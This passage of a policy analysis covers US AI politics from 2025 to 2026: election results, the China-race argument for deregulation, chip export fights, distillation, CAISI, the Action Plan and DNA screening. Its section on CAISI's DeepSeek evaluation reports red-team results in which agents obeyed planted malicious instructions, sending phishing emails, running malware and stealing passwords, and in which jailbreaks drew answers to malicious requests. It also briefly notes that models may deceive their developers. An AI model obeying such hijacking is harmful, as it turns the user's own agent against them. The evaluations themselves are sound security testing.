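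The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted because each covered a single subject. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. People who vote against a data center may be thinking about electricity bills, water or noise, and may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. But accelerationists need data centers, so the opposition is a problem for them whatever the reasons behind it.

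### How analysts read the results

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credited anger over data centers with helping the Democrats win. An NBC exit poll cited by Gage seems to support this, as 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) thought that AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The poll result and Hashim's view can both be right, because voters who were always going to choose the Democrat can honestly call AI a major factor, and the poll doesn't separate them from voters who changed their minds.

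Hashim nevertheless expected large effects on policy. He predicted that early in 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. That would be nearly the opposite of what Leading the Future had paid for. He also thought members of Congress would be less afraid of the industry's money after seeing it fail.

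Lawyers advising companies focused on investigations, which don't require new legislation. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale told AI companies to expect more congressional oversight, check their exposure in states with new attorneys general, and think carefully before making voluntary promises. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expected subpoenas early in 2027. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an essay published on 1 December, that her party shouldn't wait for the 2028 election to act.

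The Democrats will still need Republican votes. Writing the morning after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, but Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

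## Competition with China as a rival explanation

Trump presented his order against state AI laws as a way to win a race with foreign adversaries, and he and his advisers defended much of their AI policy the same way. If they deregulated AI because they feared China, US policy might have changed just as much without e/acc.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for deregulation has four steps:

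1. AI will largely decide which countries have economic and military power.
2. China is close enough behind the United States to overtake it.
3. Regulation slows American developers enough to affect the result.
4. The United States should therefore remove its AI rules and avoid making new ones.

Republicans made most of this case when Kratsios presented the Action Plan to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Ted Cruz called the race "existential" for the American economy and warned that a Chinese victory could bring a world order "built on surveillance and coercion". Ted Budd cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

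AI already helps armies choose targets and hackers find weaknesses, so the first premise is plausible. But a country's power may depend more on how widely people use its technology than on whether it has the best model. Kratsios himself told the senators that foreign adoption of American AI was as critical as having the best models. A lead of a few months would also matter little unless the leading country could use it to stay ahead permanently.

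There is good evidence that China is close. Kratsios said the United States had a comfortable lead in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were months behind the best American ones. But Kratsios's dates weaken the third premise. Biden signed his AI order only in October 2023, and its reporting duty applied to few companies. Federal AI regulation therefore can't explain much of the ground China gained before 2024.

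The third premise is the weakest when applied to the rules that Trump removed, because the quarterly reports that Biden's officials proposed would have been a small burden on companies. Stricter rules could be a much larger one. A three-month wait for a licence, for example, might use up half of a six-month American lead. But research might be delayed less than sales, because a company waiting to release one model can still train the next.

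China also regulates AI. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public, and its developers have narrowed the gap with their American competitors anyway. This shows that a country can regulate its AI companies and still catch up, but China's rules are largely about political content, so they don't prove that strict safety testing would put little burden on developers.

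Tammy Baldwin, the senior Democrat at the hearing, argued that clear guardrails and responsible use would help American competitiveness. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in remarks quoted by Hausenloy that the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants safety rules and also wants to keep advanced chips from China, because a longer American lead would give developers more time to make their systems safe. Cruz joked on his podcast that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese," a preference that makes sense only if Americans can control their own robots.

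Someone who accepts the first two premises could therefore want more public research, tighter chip controls or stricter security at AI companies. Only the third premise makes fear of China a reason to deregulate, and accelerationists have argued for it forcefully. *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) attributes America's long-term advantage to "enabling builders rather than slowing them down" in a summary of their conversation with Sacks.

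### The race before e/acc

Trump signed the first presidential order on AI on 11 February 2019, more than three years before anyone used the e/acc label. It made it government policy to "sustain and enhance" American leadership in AI, and his January 2025 order used the same two verbs about AI dominance. The wording is ordinary official language, but the repetition suggests that whoever drafted the later order was working from the earlier one.

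The 2019 order also directed agencies to reduce barriers to AI and protect the American advantage from strategic competitors. In November 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hamper AI. Trump's first administration thus already favoured light regulation and linked AI to national power. It also wanted agencies to build public trust and protect civil liberties.

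Congress had its own advisers on the subject. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became its chairman. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted:

- federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026;
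- American chip technology to stay at least two generations ahead of China's;
- more highly skilled immigrants;
- better testing of military AI, and human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The commissioners took the Chinese threat as seriously as anyone in Trump's second administration, but most of their proposals would have given the government more to do.

Biden restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, when the e/acc movement was five months old and little known outside Twitter. Sullivan had said a few weeks earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just within the limits, and Biden's officials tightened the limits in October 2023.

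Both parties believed the US was racing China on AI before Trump returned to office. That belief helps explain why AI was a priority in January 2025, but not why federal safety policy changed that month, since Biden's officials held the same belief when they wrote the safety rules.

### What DeepSeek changed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 performed about as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million in computing. That figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, but it alarmed investors who had assumed that advanced AI needed ever more chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called the release a "wake-up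 call" for American industry, and Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

DeepSeek can't have caused the repeal of Biden's AI order. Trump had promised the repeal in December 2023 and signed it on the day the company released its R1 model. He signed his own AI order on 23 January, four days before the stock market fell.

It did make the second premise much easier to argue. In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as a sign of how narrow the American lead had become. It also wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones couldn't rely on fair use of copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". At the time, OpenAI was defending itself against copyright lawsuits from authors and newspapers.

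Huang thought export controls on chips had spurred Chinese companies to improve, and in May 2025 he called the controls "a failure". Hawks replied that DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the Biden administration tightened the limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

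### Why chip exports are a better test

Hawks and accelerationists could both approve when Trump repealed a domestic rule, but chip sales to China divide them. Hausenloy describes two ways to win the race, "Accelerate America" and "Obstruct China", and thinks officials lean further towards obstruction the more they fear advanced AI itself.

People who favour selling American chips to China argue that foreign developers who build on the chips will come to depend on them, that every sale takes a customer from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and that the revenue pays for better American chips. Hawks answer that China's main shortage is computing power. They expect Chinese companies to use American chips to catch up while their government builds up Huawei anyway.

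Verdon's 2022 notes leave technology to markets and offer no reason to block a sale. Nvidia had a simpler reason to favour sales to China, which was one of its largest markets.

### The diffusion rule

A week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set licensing terms for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most other countries faced caps. The caps were meant to stop Chinese companies from getting or using the chips through third countries. Anthropic supported the approach but wanted changes. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and praised Trump's first-term policies in the same statement.

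In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American partners and allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That week Trump was touring the Middle East with Kratsios, and he struck deals to bring American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia stood to gain large new customers who would otherwise have faced caps.

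The opponents of the rule won completely, but they included dozens of governments that resented their place in the middle tier, and those governments' objections alone might have been enough to defeat the rule. Commerce promised a replacement, and for the next eighteen months exporters were unsure which parts of the old guidance still applied.

### The H20 and the AI exports order

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with Biden's tighter export limits. It is much slower than the company's best chips, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Hawks wanted to stop its sale to China because reasoning models such as R1 use a lot of computing power to answer questions. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect banned sales. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase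 commitments.

Huang met Trump in July to lobby him, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Sacks argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also tied the licences to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, a reason unrelated to AI. Twenty security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, asked Lutnick to reverse the decision.

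Trump instead arranged for the government to take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. Nvidia had won the argument but gained little, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

Trump signed the order promoting AI exports that month, alongside the Action Plan. The order directed the Commerce Department to invite companies to propose packages of American chips, models and applications for foreign buyers, with government help. Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had spent much of Trump's first term asking other countries to reject Huawei's telecoms equipment when the West struggled to offer an alternative. He wanted American AI in place around the world before China could export its own chips.

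This order had no obvious losers, since Nvidia could expect to supply many of the packages and hawks could accept sales to friendly countries. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to go further and build a "tech-NATO" of countries with shared standards. The order is better evidence for the race explanation than for e/acc, because it uses government help to win markets and addresses a problem Kratsios had encountered years before.

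### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, by the measure that American export officials use. Trump did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Hawks in both parties opposed such sales. Four days before Trump's announcement, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced a bill to block them for 30 months. On the day of the announcement, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a network smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China, and the prosecutor described the chips as building blocks of AI superiority.

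Nvidia had also just defeated the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Indiana Republican Jim Banks that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied to keep the act out of the annual defence bill and had White House support. Banks later told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act.

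These two chip decisions are the clearest victories for those who wanted to sell to China over the China hawks. They are weak evidence of e/acc's influence in particular, because an official who rejected everything in Andreessen's manifesto might have made the same choices. Sacks was on the winning side, but Nvidia wanted the revenue, and Trump wanted a share of it and good relations with Xi Jinping.

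Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200 chips in China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in data centers abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspected it of sending Nvidia chips to China itself, which Megaspeed denied.

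The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly attacked the Commerce Department. He said that Treasury, State, Defence and the US Trade Representative had wanted to restrict Megaspeed for months but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). Bessent also said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chip above the H100. This appears to conflict with Trump's decision on the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory.

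Commerce issued a rule on remote access within days, and it took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explain, it has three main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Data centers that already do so must get a licence within 90 days.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exemption for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters.
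- Most of Biden's diffusion rule is formally repealed, including its controls on model weights.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer can rent the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s before the rule applies, a small number for a company training a frontier model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas chips entirely.

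The hawks won this dispute. Unusually, Commerce said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. All five newly restricted countries had been in the capped middle tier of the diffusion rule, so the administration brought back part of the policy it had abandoned in 2025. Nvidia stands to lose sales to Asian data centers with Chinese customers, but the exemption protects its sales to American cloud companies in the same countries.

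Trump didn't fully side with the hawks. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China and said, "I understand both sides of it" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). He left that day for Asia, where he expected to see Xi for the third time in a year. He also said that the push to bring back Huang "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, citing assurances from the US government that he posed no security risk (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026).

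### Congress and Nvidia

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, something he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Huang also said that Trump had called him twice while out of office, and that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

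The Commerce Department may also have helped Nvidia. The company's top lawyer contacted the department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and said a senior Commerce official had given permission, according to unnamed officials cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors have announced no charges.

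In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) made the race argument from a seller's position. He wrote that America "must win the global AI competition," that the world's AI should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first. Banks thought the last point sounded like the bill Nvidia had opposed a year earlier and asked whether Huang now supported it.

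Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, backed tougher chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal, three bills had needed only his approval to join the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or similar monitoring for exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment. Congress had not passed the package as of early December.

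Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), she calls for an end to "unlimited development" of AI but says Americans oppose arming China's military with American AI, whatever they think of regulation. She and Nvidia both appeal to American security, but their positions are nearly opposite.

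### The distillation dispute

Chinese companies can also learn from American models without American chips. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Companies commonly distill their own models, and the practice isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competitors.

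OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Sacks made the same accusation on television. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers catch up with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

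If the American official is right, the case for deregulation is weaker, because each stronger model an American company releases also gives its Chinese rivals a better model to distill. Faster releases would then help both countries. The United States might protect its lead better through new regulation requiring companies to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious use. Distillation also makes chip controls less effective, though not useless, because a developer still needs chips to train on the American model's answers.

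### Motive or justification

Some officials clearly believed that the US was in a race with China. Kratsios was already working on that competition in 2019, when there was no e/acc movement to please and there were few AI safety rules to oppose. The administration also took steps that officials who cared only about helping the industry would not have taken. It banned the H20 in April 2025 even though Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, and it restricted remote access in 2026 just before Trump met Xi.

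Other decisions are hard to explain if winning the race was the main aim. Trump cleared the H200 chip for sale to China on 8 December 2025. Three days later, in the name of American dominance, he ordered officials to fight state AI laws, some of which require little more than disclosure. A large supply of better chips would probably help Chinese developers more than having to publish a safety framework would hurt American ones. Baldwin also told Kratsios that the administration had cancelled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in health research grants, and warned that such attacks on research would badly damage the country's ability to compete.

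Sacks could answer that selling chips to China would help the United States compete by keeping China dependent on American technology. He may have believed this, but Chinese officials were already discouraging buyers from choosing the H20, which was evidence against it.

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American primacy as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowing of AI as strategically dangerous. But when Trump first promised to cancel Biden's AI order, in Iowa in 2023, he complained about censorship rather than national security.

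Companies more plainly used the race with China as a justification. OpenAI cited it when asking for protection from copyright claims, and Nvidia cited it when arguing for selling chips to China itself.

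## Safety measures kept or added in 2025

Rivalry with China also gave the administration a reason to keep some AI safety work, since officials who expect an adversary to build dangerous models need to know what they can do. In 2025 Trump's officials mocked "safety" in speeches but kept the government's AI testers, planned research on controlling AI, and ordered tighter checks on synthetic DNA. Trump also signed a law against sexual deepfakes.

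### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Early in 2025 the AI Safety Institute looked likely to close. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and its staff weren't invited to the Paris summit where Vance spoke. The administration then began firing probationary employees, recent hires with weak job protection, across the government. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was so new, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Such cuts fall hardest on any new office, so they are weaker evidence of hostility to AI safety than they seemed. Gutting the institute also didn't fit the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST, the institute's parent agency, and its AI work at his confirmation hearing, according to Fortune (2025).

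In early March NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement instructing them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. Some teams could continue their work under another name, since testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack can also be called security research. But research on bias in lending would be harder to justify without mentioning fairness.

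On 3 June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had long used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit them. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since he also promised to keep AI secure to national security standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI several tasks:

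- write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- compare American AI with that of adversaries, and look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

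The first two continue the institute's work, while the last is trade diplomacy, which is unusual for a testing laboratory. The word "demonstrable" matters because a tester can show that today's model gives useful advice on a pathogen but can't easily show that a future model will deceive its developers.

Testing agreements with companies continued after the change. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's first two, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and that the company had fixed them within a business day. A taskforce of government testers also grew, from six agencies, including Commerce, Defence, Energy and Homeland Security, to more than ten by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety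 Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

AI companies wanted the institute to survive. Before Trump took office, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were pressing Congress to fund it and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Companies get expert testing from such a body, which they can cite when arguing against compulsory rules. An administration close to the industry therefore had little to gain by closing it.

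CAISI remained small and easy to disrupt. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had no statute of its own, though in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte that would put it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can rename CAISI again or close it.

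### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its best-known evaluation of 2025 on 30 September. Its staff compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

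- **Ability.** The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- **Hijacking.** Testers planted malicious instructions in the path of AI agents working on ordinary tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey than those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
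- **Jailbreaking.** With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates". They support that claim on ability, although the report's findings on ability and cost may not describe the same American product. In the security results, American models refused malicious requests because their developers had trained them to, so the Commerce Department was presenting safety training as a national advantage. That differed from Vance's warning in Paris about "hand-wringing".

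The jailbreak result is less useful for judging the risk from determined attackers, because a skilled one can remove safeguards by retraining a copy of a model whose weights have been released. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, and OpenAI released them for one of the four American models. The hijacking result matters more to ordinary businesses, which don't want their own agents to hand over passwords.

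The Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda, and Lutnick credited the plan for the evaluation. The evaluation therefore gave both China hawks and opponents of "woke AI" information they wanted. CAISI used American models as the standard of comparison and did not set out to judge whether they were safe enough.

### The Action Plan's safety provisions

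In their introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that the government must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The plan recommends ways to do so in several sections. Most of these non-binding recommendations name an agency, but none sets aside money.

One section of the plan covers interpretability (working out why a model produces an answer), control (keeping a system within limits even when it misbehaves) and robustness (resisting inputs designed to make it fail). It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." Safety researchers had been saying this for years, but the plan gives a military reason to care about it, since commanders can't rely on unpredictable systems. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a programme with CAISI and the National Science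 Foundation (NSF), and that academics try to break AI systems at government hackathons.

Analysts disagreed about how much the plan did for this research. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, described a "major investment" in it as central to the plan. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from a free-market think tank, listed interpretability among the plan's "high-stakes gaps". The programme had no budget, so it is hard to call it a major investment, but AEI was too harsh if it meant that the plan ignored the subject. Raj Korpan objected in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* that the administration was "gutting" the NSF while giving it much of the work.

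The research budget remained a problem in 2026. In July the government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science, but Kratsios told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge won't necessarily fund research on controlling AI.

The plan's section on national security testing says that frontier models could soon bring "novel national security risks", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also says that dangers in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have, which makes testing useful even to an official concerned only about China. CAISI was to lead the tests "in partnership with" developers, so a company could still decline. The plan also recommended that CAISI hold meetings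 on testing methods at least twice a year, one of its few recommendations with a timetable.

On incident response, the plan asks what happens when an AI system fails in a hospital, power grid or other essential service. It recommends three main steps:

- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where companies and agencies share warnings about AI security threats.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would add AI to the manuals that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack.
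- NIST would work with industry on standards and equipment for emergency response teams.

These are sensible preparations, but the plan sets no date for any of them. CISA was also losing roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. In January 2026, a House subcommittee was still collecting ideas for laws to advance the plan, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

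The plan made faster progress towards a binding rule on biosecurity, where Trump had already signed an order.

### The biological research order and DNA screening

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. He ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that lack adequate oversight, and told agencies to suspend such research in the United States until they had a new policy. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease.

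The order also gave officials 90 days to replace the government's rules on DNA synthesis. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post, or print it on a benchtop machine. Someone planning an attack could do the same with part of a virus, and AI could help with the steps that used to require an expert. Screening involves comparing the sequence with known dangers and making basic checks on the customer's identity and purpose.

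Biden's AI executive order called for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, and his officials issued a framework in 2024 that relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but his Action Plan sought to make screening stricter through enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

Officials took their time. They issued the policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers, and those suppliers must:

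- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified;
- verify customers, report orders the software flags and keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must not print anything that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their whole university.

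Experts interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but found gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary by 王 (2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that an attacker could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the machines that laboratories already own, which manufacturers may buy back but don't have to. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NIST has much to do quickly, and NTI notes that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

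The November policy deals only with DNA orders, so other biological risks from AI need other measures. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also discusses general-purpose models, biological data and specialised biological AI tools in its chapter on prevention.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Two weeks after the biology order, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had sponsored. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2. Melania Trump had campaigned for it.

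The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for handling these requests, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't comply.

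Free-speech groups feared that platforms would meet the deadline by deleting whatever anyone complained about. The objection is serious because a small website can't easily verify every request in two days and faces no equivalent penalty for removing a lawful picture. Trump added to the critics' concerns in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. His administration had accused its predecessor of censorship, but it accepted a law that orders websites to take down images, evidently because it thought the harm was bad enough to justify one.

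### Why Republicans supported these measures

Republicans could back both measures without accepting the case for regulating AI in general. Cruz told the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 that "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." His framework for AI legislation combined fewer rules for developers with action against fraud and scams, especially those aimed at the elderly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act fits this approach because it punishes people who post fakes and puts duties on the websites that host them, but doesn't specify what developers of image models must build. The victims are also easy to identify, many are teenage girls, and few politicians want to defend the people who make the pictures.

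Limits on risky biological research appealed to many Republicans, who believe that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and that American health agencies had funded such research there. The limits were a way to restrain scientists and officials they already distrusted. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) identifies further reasons for support for DNA screening, including security concerns in both parties, a series of biosecurity incidents and suppliers who wanted rules in law. A common rule protects suppliers that pay for screening against competitors that don't. In 2026, both chambers had bipartisan bills to extend screening beyond federally funded buyers.

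General AI rules had few of these advantages. They were meant to prevent disasters that hadn't happened, and they would have placed duties on the developers that Republicans wanted to see beat China. Many Republicans also associated them with Biden. The AI industry was much better organised against such rules than DNA suppliers were against screening.

### Which harms the measures covered

| Harm | Measure | Who has a legal duty | Position by early December 2026 |
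|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | CAISI's tests of frontier models | Nobody, since developers volunteer | Testing on $10 million a year |
| Engineered pathogens | DNA screening policy | Federally funded researchers, through their grants, and certified suppliers | Issued, with full effect in October 2027 |
| Insecure or censored Chinese models | CAISI's comparisons | Nobody | DeepSeek report published in 2025 |
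| Unpredictable AI behaviour | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Nobody | DARPA named as lead, with no sum or deadline in the plan |
| AI failures in essential services | Warning centre and response manuals | Nobody | Homeland Security and CISA named, with no sum or deadline in the plan |
| Sexual deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who post them, and platforms | In force |

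None of the measures in the table imposes a legal duty on frontier model developers regarding how they build or test their models. Trump revoked the reporting requirement in January 2025 and did not replace it.

Bias and misinformation lost the most federal attention. The Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk, which many companies use voluntarily. Loss of human control received slightly more attention, as the plan proposed research that might help prevent it. But the plan left it off the list of dangers to test for in frontier models, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and security vulnerabilities. Officials told CAISI to look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems but not in American ones, although a model can learn to deceive its developers in any country.

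### Continuity or contraction

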